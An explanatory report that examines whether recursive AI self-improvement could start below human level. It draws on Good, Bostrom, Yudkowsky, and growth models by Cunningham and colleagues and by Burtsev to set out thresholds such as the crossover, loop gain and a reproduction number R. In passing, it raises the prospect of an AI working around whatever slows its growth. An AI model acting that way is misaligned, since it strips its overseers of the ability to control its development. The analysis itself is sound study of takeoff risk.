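# Whether an intelligence explosion could begin before AI reaches human level

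## The argument that self-improvement could start below human level

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-amplifying rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). The proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. Humans may still take part. Writers on the subject have usually put the start of the explosion at or above human level. In their survey of the arguments, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) took human-level AI as the first milestone and asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would then lead to vastly superhuman AI.

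A less familiar claim is that the explosion could begin earlier, among systems that do useful research but are at or below human level overall. Below, the term "moderately capable" refers to such systems. If the claim is right, the self-amplifying process would already be running when AI passes human level.

### The ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

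Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outdo the cleverest human at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines but was poor at poetry and politics would serve the argument just as well, if such a machine can exist. On Good's reasoning, ultraintelligence is enough to start the explosion, but he gave no argument that it is necessary.

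Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good had required only a machine "good enough" to design an even better one. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so he expected a very short transition from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt. The argument for an early explosion also implies a short transition, but for almost the opposite reason, which is that intermediate machines would be useful enough to improve their successors.

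By 1965, Good gave a larger role to the intermediate stage, before an ultraintelligent machine exists. He wrote that during this stage men and machines in very close partnership would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats, with the machine providing speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the human providing imagination. He expected such feats to attract large grants for further development by about 1980. This is a kind of feedback loop, because work done with machines far below human level brings in funding for further development.

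### The equation and the crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, turned Good's single step into a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement per unit of effort. Bostrom points out that the expression is only qualitative, because nobody has yet specified units for intelligence, effort and resistance. He identifies three sources of optimization power: the system itself, the project that builds it, and the rest of the world, including chip makers and university researchers.

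The crossover is the point beyond which the system's own actions contribute more optimization power to its improvement than the project and the rest of the world do together. Bostrom adds that this should hold across all significant dimensions of improvement, which is a demanding condition.

Suppose that a team of engineers supplies 100 units of effort a month, that an AI system supplies one unit a month for each point of its intelligence, and that every 100 units of effort raise its intelligence by one point. At 20 points, the system supplies 20 of the 120 units and gains 1.2 points a month. At 100 points, it reaches the crossover, where it supplies as much effort as the engineers, and it gains 2 points a month. At 300 points, it supplies three quarters of the effort and gains 4 points a month, though the engineers still work at the same pace. The example doesn't determine where human level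 falls on this scale, so the crossover could come before human level (if that is 200 points, for instance) or after it (if it is 60).

Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) stays constant, and only the system works on improving itself. It devotes all its intelligence to the task, so its intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and outside effort alone has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. Once the system's own contribution matches the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months capacity has grown a thousandfold. He offers both cases as illustrations because the real shape of the recalcitrance curve is unknown.

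Chapter 4 of the book places human level before the crossover. Bostrom sets a "human baseline" at the abilities of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. When a machine reaches this baseline, the takeoff begins, which is his term for the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman intelligence. The system may then reach the crossover "during the takeoff phase." Between the baseline and the crossover, people still supply most of the optimization power.

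This order comes more from how Bostrom frames his question than from an argument he makes. He asks how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, so his diagram starts the takeoff at human level. His definition of the crossover compares two amounts of effort and doesn't mention human level. In his notes, he also allows that the crossover may be gradual, with the system coming to outperform the outside research team on one development task after another, and he names the ability to do design work on itself as the cognitive ability that matters most.

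In Chapter 6, Bostrom says recursive self-improvement begins when the AI becomes better than its human programmers at a single skill, AI design. But he also thinks that building a machine that truly excels at this skill, or at any of several others of strategic importance, appears to be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general human-level AI. If he is right, a machine would master AI design only along with most other human abilities, so there would be little or no gap between mastering AI design and reaching human level in which an early explosion could start.

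### Why human level is a bundle

Human level means performance about equal to a competent human's across nearly all cognitive tasks. A profile over many dimensions would represent cognitive ability most accurately. Bostrom draws it on a single dimension, but concedes in a note that he does so only to keep the drawing simple. He also imagines learning that some future AI has an IQ of 6,455. We would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer test questions extremely well and do little else.

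People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can write a good research paper can usually also plan a week's work and notice when a colleague is joking. This need not be true of a machine. Because the definition of human level covers nearly all cognitive tasks, a system with one cluster of weak abilities is still below human level, however strong it is elsewhere.

Two different kinds of AI count as "below human level", and an early intelligence explosion could start from either, for different reasons. The first kind does AI research better than people but is worse than they are at much else. The second is worse than a competent researcher even at research, but it is fast, cheap to run and available in thousands of copies.

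The order also depends on which human defines human level. Bostrom uses a representative adult, and very few representative adults could improve an AI system. A machine that only just matched one would add little to the work of a specialist team, so it is natural to picture the crossover coming after human level. If a machine had the specialists' skills but lacked many of the representative adult's, it would be equally natural to picture the crossover coming first.

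### The premises

Several authors supply parts of the argument for an early explosion. Together the parts run as follows.

1. What matters for an intelligence explosion is AI's contribution to AI research, not its general intelligence.
2. AI research requires only some human abilities.
3. Numbers, speed and human help can make up for lower quality.
4. Further progress does not get harder fast enough to cancel the gains.
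5. So an intelligence explosion could begin below human level, and the moderately capable stage would be short.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of the first premise in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his report *Situational Awareness* (2024): "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, likewise ties very rapid technological progress to AI that can "meaningfully substitute for human research labour", which is only one kind of work. Benthall (2015) argues against Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, but agrees that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities that serve to increase intelligence.

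The share of the research that the AI can do still matters a great deal. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05% of their time, and its next improvements arrive 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback is far too small to notice. It would become noticeable if Google's products organised its employees' thoughts, cooked their meals and drove their cars, so that a 10% improvement in everything made the staff nearly 10% more productive. By analogy, an AI that is very good at only a small part of AI research would barely speed up the development of the next AI.

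The argument depends on the abilities listed in the second premise being few enough for a system below human level to have, yet broad enough to cover most of the work. One commenter under *Superintelligence 6* saw no reason why the first program that is good at improving algorithms should also be a full AI that pursues aims in the real world. People could run such a program on its own source code, an abstract task that avoids most real-world complications. Bostrom finds a similar case conceivable, in which a specialised engineering AI lacks skills in other areas. But he worries that engineering might in practice require a wide range of abilities, such as working out what users want, modelling how a design will behave in use, and coping with unexpected bugs.

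The main support for the third premise is that software is easy to copy. Bostrom estimates that a million dollars could expand a system that runs on a single PC by a factor of thousands, although expanding one that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more. If a billion copies of a program stored knowledge in a common format, they could pool their databases every hour, and each copy would have what the others had just learned. Bostrom expects more copies to help at least with tasks that divide easily into parts, though the copies would need to coordinate to provide the full benefit.

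The most striking figures are for AGI, meaning AI that already has roughly human-level general intelligence. Aschenbrenner envisages hundreds of millions of AGIs compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. An explosion that began below human level would need large numbers of AI researchers to speed up progress even though each was worse than a person in at least some respects.

Human help can fill some of the gaps, much as in Good's partnership of human imagination and machine speed. But Bostrom's inequality compares the system's effort with people's, so the more people contribute, the later the crossover comes, even if their help speeds up progress.

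The fourth premise concerns recalcitrance. Suppose that in the example with the engineers, each point of intelligence took twice as much effort to gain by the time the system reached 100 points. The system would still be at the crossover, doing half the work, but it would gain only 1 point a month, less than the 1.2 it gained at 20 points. An explosion also needs a loop gain above 1. Loop gain is how much one unit of AI improvement adds to the next round after allowing for rising difficulty. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as effort does in his model, growth approaches a constant rate and there is no explosion. He is wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, because Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first. Bostrom compares the later course to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the edges are done and easier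 again when few pieces remain.

If all four premises hold, the system's contribution can become large enough to drive progress before its weakest abilities match a person's. From then on, each gain in ability increases the effort behind the next, and AI spends little time in the moderately capable range.

### The opposing thesis

The opposing thesis is that the moderately capable stage would last for years or decades, as a longer version of the partnership Good described. AI systems would do real research throughout and get better at it each year, but people would still supply something essential that the systems lacked.

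Some of the grounds for this argument are older than today's AI systems. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thinking cannot speed up progress much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. It also reports that the economist Robin Hanson asked why the explosion argument does not apply to other tools that help people make better tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart's plan to use computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools.

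The view that AI will remain moderately capable for a long time is easy to confuse with two others. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024), in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, goes further and expects no intelligence explosion this decade, "or maybe ever". Someone who expects a long moderately capable stage can accept that an explosion will come at the end of it. Bostrom describes a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, which he thinks is less likely than a faster one but cannot exclude. He measures takeoff from human level to strong superintelligence, so even a very slow takeoff in his sense could follow a brief period below human level.

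If one of the four premises fails, it doesn't follow that the stage of moderately capable AI would be long either. Suppose that AI research needs nearly every human ability, so that no explosion can begin below human level. Human researchers with ample money and computing power might still bring AI through that stage in a few years through ordinary research. The stage would last for decades only if something slowed human researchers as well as AI's self-improvement.

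## Crossover, self-sustaining feedback and human level as separate thresholds

How long AI stays moderately capable depends partly on the order in which it passes three thresholds: the crossover, a loop gain of 1, and human level. The argument for an early explosion requires the loop gain to pass 1 before AI reaches human level.

AI can reach any one of the three thresholds without the other two, though Good's argument makes them easy to confuse because he assumed that his ultraintelligent machine would pass them all. A program that rewrites its own code every night has passed the crossover, but if it finds a smaller saving each time, its loop gain is below 1. The loop gain can be above 1 without a crossover if people do most of the work of building research tools, but each tool speeds up work on the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty. A human-level machine that spends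 all its time running a household has passed neither of the other thresholds.

### What counts as "mainly driven by the system"

Comparing amounts of effort, as Bostrom does, works well when the efforts add up. In the earlier example of the engineers, the system at 300 points does 75% of the work, so progress would fall by 75% without the AI and by 25% without the engineers. Each of these three figures puts the system past the crossover.

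The tests give different results when the AI and the humans need each other. Suppose that every experiment takes one hour of human judgement, to decide what is worth trying and what the result means, and nine hours of coding, which AI does. A team with 100 hours a week to spend on judgement runs 100 experiments, and the AI does 900 of the 1,000 hours of work. Without the AI, the team would have to fit the coding into its own 100 hours and would run only ten experiments, a loss of 90%. Without the people, there would be no experiments, a loss of 100%. The system is far past the crossover if measured by hours or by the loss of the AI, but losing the people would still reduce output more than losing the AI.

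The two losses add up to 190%, so they can't be shares of a single total. If the code later becomes too complex for people to write, removing either the AI or the people would stop the research, and both losses would be 100%. Because the research would need both, the question of which one mainly drives progress would have no answer.

Research effort can be counted in hours, but an hour of judgement may be worth far more than an hour of coding. Bostrom weights effort by its quality, which requires an exchange rate between different kinds of work, and prices can provide one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab keeps its costs as low as possible, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in that input. If AI accounts for 20% of such a lab's research spending,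 1% more AI labour yields 0.2% more research effort.

If the AI does 90% of the hours, as in the example, and an hour of judgement costs $200 while an hour of AI coding costs $5, the AI accounts for only about 18% of the spending. Share of spending is also a limited measure, because the rule describes small changes and holds only where a lab can trade a little of one input for a little of another. A lab may still be unable to do without an input that makes up a small share of its spending.

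The results of the removal tests also depend on how long people have to adapt. A lab that lost its AI tools overnight might get almost nothing done that week, but within a year it could hire programmers and recover much of its pace.

It is also hard to decide what counts as part of "the system". *Superintelligence 6* rephrases the crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. By that test, Google in the earlier example would reach the crossover once its products ran its employees' lives, even though people still did the thinking. Bostrom would count those employees as part of the project that builds the system, so their work would not count as the system's own contribution.

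Cunningham and colleagues call research and development automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. AI's actual share of the work might stay small long after that, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in these jobs. Even full automation doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for acceleration.

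These problems matter less than they seem to, because an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether humans or AI deserve the credit. Whether progress amplifies depends on how much one improvement adds to the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for every case from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it.

### The chain reaction

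The usual comparison is with a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and the atom releases more neutrons. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes the first human-made reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi had his team raise k by slowly pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off. Once k passed 1, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

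Feedback can be strong even when k is below 1. If k is 0.9, one neutron from outside leads to 0.9 further neutrons, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of ten. AI tools could likewise multiply the effect of human research tenfold while the loop gain stayed below 1, but progress would still die away if people stopped contributing.

The speed of growth depends on the generation time as well as k. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, and about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would not have sustained itself. If k had been 1.0006 for the fast neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the generation time is how long an improvement in AI takes to produce better research on the next AI. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the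 AI reinvests its gains quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

He also describes a "fizzle", in which returns on thinking are only logarithmic. If an AI puts in 1,000 units of cognitive work, it gains about 6.91 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000). When it reinvests them, it has 1,006.91 units, which raises the gain to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

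Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and points out where the comparison fails. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understands AI algorithms well enough to make a comparable forecast. Bricks also can't push a neutron-absorbing rod back out, whereas an AI might find ways around whatever was slowing its growth.

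The comparison also fails because research improvements, unlike neutrons, aren't interchangeable. One may speed up a single calculation, while another changes how every later model learns. And k stays the same until somebody moves the rod, whereas each advance in AI changes both the researchers and the remaining problems, so the loop gain can rise or fall at every step.

The number 1 also has a different meaning in the two cases. In a pile with a constant k above 1, the reaction grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. AI progress was already roughly exponential by some measures when people did nearly all the research. For AI, the threshold is whether the growth rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

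### Adding up the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this kind of acceleration. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. One simple measure of it is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Suppose first that a fixed team of people does all the research. Its past discoveries may help by providing better tools and ideas, or hinder by using up the easy improvements. The direct feedback is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to the efficiency already reached. If it is 0.4, doubling efficiency raises the pace of improvement by a factor of 1.32 (2 to the power 0.4). The pace would have to double to keep percentage growth constant, so the growth rate falls by about a third. Growth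 would speed up by itself only if the direct feedback were above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, it has been well below 1, and steady growth has required more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AI helps find efficiency improvements. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable for the same training compute, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. If 1% more efficiency gives 0.8% more capability, and 1% more capability speeds up improvement by 0.5%, then 1% more efficiency speeds up improvement by 0.4% through AI (0.8 × 0.5). Elasticities multiply along a route and add across separate routes, so including the direct feedback of 0.4 brings the total to 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the pace of improvement by 1.74. This is less than double, so the growth rate still falls, but only by 13%.

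If AI became more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability sped up improvement by 0.9%, the AI route would contribute 0.72 and the total would be 1.12. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise the pace by a factor of 2.17, and the growth rate would rise by about 9%. The general condition is:

direct feedback + (elasticity of improvement to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

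Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration, because progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their rough calibration puts present AI research below the threshold. As long as the direct feedback is below 1, the same condition can take the form of a loop gain:

AI feedback ÷ (1 − direct feedback) > 1

The denominator measures how strongly progress slows without help from AI. In the example it is 0.6, so the loop gain is 0.67 with the weaker AI and 1.2 with the more useful one.

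AI doesn't have to do most of the research to meet this condition. Suppose that it accounts for 40% of research spending, that each 1% gain in efficiency improves AI as much as a 2% increase in AI labour would, and that improvements arrive in proportion to research effort. The AI route then contributes 0.8 (0.4 × 2), and adding direct feedback of 0.4 brings the total to 1.2. AI with 90% of the spending could still fall short. If each 1% gain in efficiency were worth only 0.5% more AI labour, the AI route would contribute 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), and the same direct feedback would bring the total to 0.85.

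The feedback may not require AI to do research. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that if this economic loop were strong enough, it would accelerate progress by itself. They expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

An acceleration may not last, because the elasticities can change. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", which stalls unless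 AI also starts to improve the other process.

Growth can keep accelerating, with a total elasticity above 1, while capability stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case in which the pace of improvement equals the current level multiplied by its logarithm. Starting from a level of 2, capability reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. If the pace instead equaled the square of the level, capability would become infinite after half a unit of time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a process that reaches infinity in finite time, a stricter meaning than the one used here.

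### Following a small lead

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by asking what happens to a small lead. His capability scale, x, is logarithmic and tracks how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. He describes it as a local measure of research capability and not a universal measure of intelligence. In his model, the speed of progress depends on:

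speed = baseline productivity × ease of further progress × effect of AI feedback

If one of two identical projects gets slightly ahead, its progress slows because it has already made the easier discoveries. The symbol σ represents how quickly progress gets harder, measured as the proportional fall in speed per unit of capability. If σ is 2.5, a lead of 0.01 units slows the project by about 2.5%.

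The leader also has better AI to do its research. The recursive gain, a, is how much each unit of capability would speed up later research if none of the benefit were lost. Some is lost when experiments fail, reviewers fall behind or good ideas never reach the next model. The share that survives the development pipeline is χ, which is between 0 and 1. If a is 3 and χ is 0.88, a lead of 0.01 speeds up the project by about 2.6%, which is slightly more than the slowdown, so the lead grows.

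Burtsev calls the ratio of the two effects the recursive reproduction number:

R = (a × χ) ÷ σ

A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The delay in the feedback doesn't move this threshold. At R = 1 the lead stays the same size, so last cycle's lead produces exactly enough extra speed to offset this cycle's extra difficulty.

The two conditions coincide when x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and the delay is negligible. Then σ equals 1 minus the direct feedback, and a × χ equals the AI feedback. In the earlier example, AI feedback is 0.72 and direct feedback is 0.4, so R is 0.72 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2, the same as the loop gain.

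Both conditions depend on AI's ability to improve AI, not on whether it has reached human level. Cunningham and colleagues make this explicit in a version of their model that separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities enter the condition for acceleration. Such an acceleration might leave AI below human level for some time, since better algorithms might improve broad capabilities less and less, for instance because those capabilities require data that is hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow capabilities more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

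The crossover is not one of the conditions either. Burtsev notes that χ can be high while people still do much of the work, as long as they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system can have a low χ if its results keep failing evaluation.

The equations don't determine whether AI will pass the loop-gain threshold before it reaches human level. That depends on how a and χ change as AI improves. If Bostrom is right that excellent AI design requires nearly every human ability, both may stay low until AI is close to human level.

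### An amplification that ends below human level

Burtsev's numerical example shows how the order could come out. He sets present capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research approach at x = 1. Progress becomes harder as AI nears the limit, and σ is 2 ÷ (1 − x). The share of the gain that survives the pipeline rises along an S-shaped curve:

χ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10x))

It is 0.5 at present, 0.88 at x = 0.2 and 0.99 at x = 0.5. The reproduction number is therefore:

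R(x) = a × χ(x) × (1 − x) ÷ 2

He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8. He uses AGI to mean something like broad competence across a chosen set of economically or scientifically relevant tasks, which is close to this report's definition of human level.

As capability increases, more of the gain gets through the pipeline but less room for improvement remains, so R rises and then falls. When a = 3, the formula gives an R of 0.75 at present. R passes 1 at about x = 0.11, peaks at about 1.06 near x = 0.2 and drops below 1 again at about x = 0.30. The amplification therefore starts and ends before the system reaches AGI at x = 0.5, where R is back to about 0.75.

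With a = 6, R starts at 1.5 and stays above 1 until about x = 0.67, so the amplification continues past AGI but ends before superintelligence. With a = 15, the amplification lasts until about x = 0.87, past both AGI and superintelligence. The table combines these ranges, calculated from the formula, with the times Burtsev obtained by running the full model with a half-year feedback delay.

| Scenario | a | Range of x where R > 1 | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
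|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI feedback | 0 | None | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | None | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | About 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 0 to about 0.67 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 0 to about 0.87 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These times are illustrative, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050 without AI feedback, broadly in line with two expert surveys. No direct measurements yet establish the recursive gain, the steepness of the χ curve or how quickly progress gets harder, and he chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and superintelligence on the scale are also illustrative.

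His choices also make any amplification almost certain to start early. With this curve for χ, R peaks near x = 0.2 whatever the value of a, so if R ever passes 1, it must do so well before AGI at x = 0.5. The amplification also ends before AGI only if a is between about 2.8 and 4.0. Below that range R never reaches 1, and above it the amplification is still going when AGI arrives.

A different curve can reverse the order. Suppose χ reached 0.5 at AGI instead of at present, perhaps because AI's research results remained unreliable until then. With a = 7, the same formula would put R above 1 only from about x = 0.57 to 0.65, entirely above AGI. The earlier example shows that amplification can begin and end below human level, but nobody has made the measurements needed to determine whether it would.

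It also assumes a fixed limit to what the current research approach can achieve. Burtsev points out that a new model architecture or training method could raise that limit and increase R again. AI could therefore go through several episodes of amplification with slower periods between them, and some episodes might come before human level and others after.

### Why the threshold is hard to see

Progress speeds up only slightly after R passes 1. In the scenario with a = 3, R stays above 1 for about five years, and the speed of progress rises by less than 2% over that period, because the benefits of better AI only slightly outweigh the growing difficulty. Near the peak, at x = 0.2, a small lead grows by roughly half a percent a year, and at that rate it would take more than a century to double.

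If R rose well above 1, the amplification would be easier to notice, but the feedback delay would still limit its speed. Burtsev shows that however much research a project does per year, the growth rate of its lead can't exceed the logarithm of R, divided by the delay. With R at 2, the lead can double at most once per development cycle. A newly amplifying system may therefore look for some time like one that is just making good progress.

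The dates also change gradually around the threshold. With a = 2.8, R peaks just below 1, yet AGI would arrive only about half a year later than with a = 3. Most of the 11 years saved on the way to AGI in the weak scenario come from ordinary feedback, which speeds up research whether or not R is above 1. Even the smooth scenario, where R never exceeds 0.18, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

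For the same reason, fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, researchers or computing power raises the baseline speed without changing R, because it strengthens the feedback and the growing difficulty in equal proportion. If baseline productivity doubled in the smooth scenario, AGI would arrive after about 11 years, sooner than the 12.9 years in the weak scenario, even though only the weak scenario ever amplifies.

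Benchmark scores can therefore rise steeply whether R is above or below 1. Burtsev argues that to tell which, researchers would have to measure how much each gain in research capability speeds up later research, how much of that benefit reaches the next model and how quickly further progress gets harder, all over several generations of AI. Measuring one lab at a time might not be enough, since he shows that labs with an R below 1 can amplify one another's progress when they share improvements.

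## Which abilities AI research requires

An early explosion requires an AI system that is good at improving AI while it still lacks many other human abilities. Bostrom doubted that such a system could exist, because he thought excellent AI design might take nearly everything a human mind can do. Much of the disagreement comes from treating AI research as a single job, when it includes making code run faster, finding out why a training run failed, inventing new ways for models to learn, and deciding which of those methods deserves a month of a lab's computing power. A system could be excellent at speeding up code but useless at choosing among new methods.

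### Research with cheap tests

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. A computer can test a new program for this within seconds, because it only has to check the program's answers and time it. An AI that proposes changes to the program doesn't need to know what the model is for, what its users are like or basic facts about physical objects. It also doesn't have to wait for laboratory work, because the code, the test and the result are all on the computer.

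Cheap tests also make an unreliable researcher useful. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of an AI's proposals works. If each test costs one cent, each success costs $10, including the failures. The cost per success rises to $10 million if each test is a training run that costs $10,000. A human expert whose proposals work one time in ten needs only $100,000 worth of runs per success, so the expert is the better choice at almost any salary.

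Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources. Their examples are inference (running a finished model) and elicitation (getting better performance out of abilities a model already has). They expect less help with architectures, the basic layouts of models, because verifying a new one takes far more resources. Since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks, Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary scaling could make AI better than people at improving algorithms before AI surpasses them in other practical areas.

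### Seed AI

The idea of starting with a limited system is as old as AI research. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand (Hall 2007, *Self-improving AI*). He proposed programming a child's mind and educating it instead, which Hall estimates would take less than 1% of the work.

Yudkowsky uses the term "seed AI" for a first system that people build to understand and rewrite its own design. It has to be a specialist in its own workings, but it can begin well below human level in other areas. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts, mostly from 2008, in which he and Hanson argued about self-improving AI. In one post, Yudkowsky compares a newly built AI to a baby. It would stall almost at once if left to improve itself, so its programmers have to keep improving it until its own improvements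 are large enough to lead to others.

He gives the example of an AI that is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is ordinary programming, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and bring a better memory to its next task. People have never been able to upgrade their own minds this way. Science gave them better methods of thinking, but their neurons kept working as before.

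It is much less clear how good at design the system would have to be. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of minds, so in principle a process can design minds far more intelligent than itself. But natural selection made up for this with an enormous number of attempts, 10^30 to 10^40 organisms by one estimate. Human engineers are far more intelligent than natural selection but have tried far fewer designs. Yudkowsky thinks an AI somewhere between the two might start an explosion. It would choose its changes less cleverly than a computer scientist but try many more of them, and it could use each success in the rest of its search.

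At the upper end of his range, he imagines an AI as good at computer science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and able to work on many problems at once. If that AI couldn't build anything better than itself, he argues, people couldn't either. He guesses that a significantly less capable AI could start an explosion, though it would have to be much more capable than an improved version of existing tools for optimizing programs. Even an AI with von Neumann's ability might be poor at manipulating people, so it could fall well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

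This argument supports a brilliant specialist better than a mediocre one. Near the top of the range, the AI surpasses nearly every human computer scientist, and Yudkowsky says he guesses the middle of the range mostly out of ignorance. He also takes seriously the possibility that an AI trying to improve itself would be like mice trying to modify mice, and would hardly do better than chance. In that case, an AI would contribute little to its own improvement until it could do competent computer science, and people would have to bring it to that point.

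### Narrow and broad capabilities

A specialist might improve quickly at its own subject and slowly at everything else. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues that separates narrow from broad capabilities, the broad ones accelerate only if they meet a further condition:

total feedback + change in pass-through > 1

Total feedback is direct feedback plus feedback through narrow capabilities. Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities increase when algorithmic efficiency increases by 1%. The change in pass-through is the percentage by which pass-through rises or falls for each 1% gain in efficiency.

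In the earlier example with the more useful AI, total feedback was 1.12 and the growth rate of efficiency kept rising. If pass-through falls by 0.2% for each 1% gain in efficiency, the sum is only 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate of broad capabilities by about 5%. The AI's usefulness elsewhere would grow more and more slowly even as algorithms improved faster and faster.

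Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. The abilities needed to improve algorithms probably overlap with those needed for mathematics and most software, because success in all of these is easy to verify. Narrow progress could also quickly become broad progress, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from few examples while in use. AI might also be good at only some parts of AI research, making gains that benchmarks capture but doing poorly at the breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments.

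All this makes a narrow acceleration coherent. But the model starts from the assumption that an AI could have the abilities AI research requires without matching humans in other abilities, so it doesn't establish that this is true. Several older arguments imply that a narrow system would soon stop improving.

### Von Neumann's critical complexity

In work published in 1966, after his death, von Neumann proposed that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Machines below that size produce simpler machines, while above it the process can become "explosive", because each machine can build others that are more complex and have more potential than itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the passage as an early statement of the idea of self-improving AI.

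If the same holds for AI design, a system below the critical complexity would, if left alone, produce successors less capable than itself. Running it faster would only speed up the decline.

But the idea doesn't imply that the critical point is near human level. Hall notes that living cells copy themselves, which no factory can do, and cells do this with essentially no intelligence. Complex organisms then evolved from simpler ones. A good test can also prevent the decline. If an AI designs 1,000 successors and 999 of them are worse than it is, its developers can keep the one that is better. They have to identify it first, so this works best where testing takes few resources.

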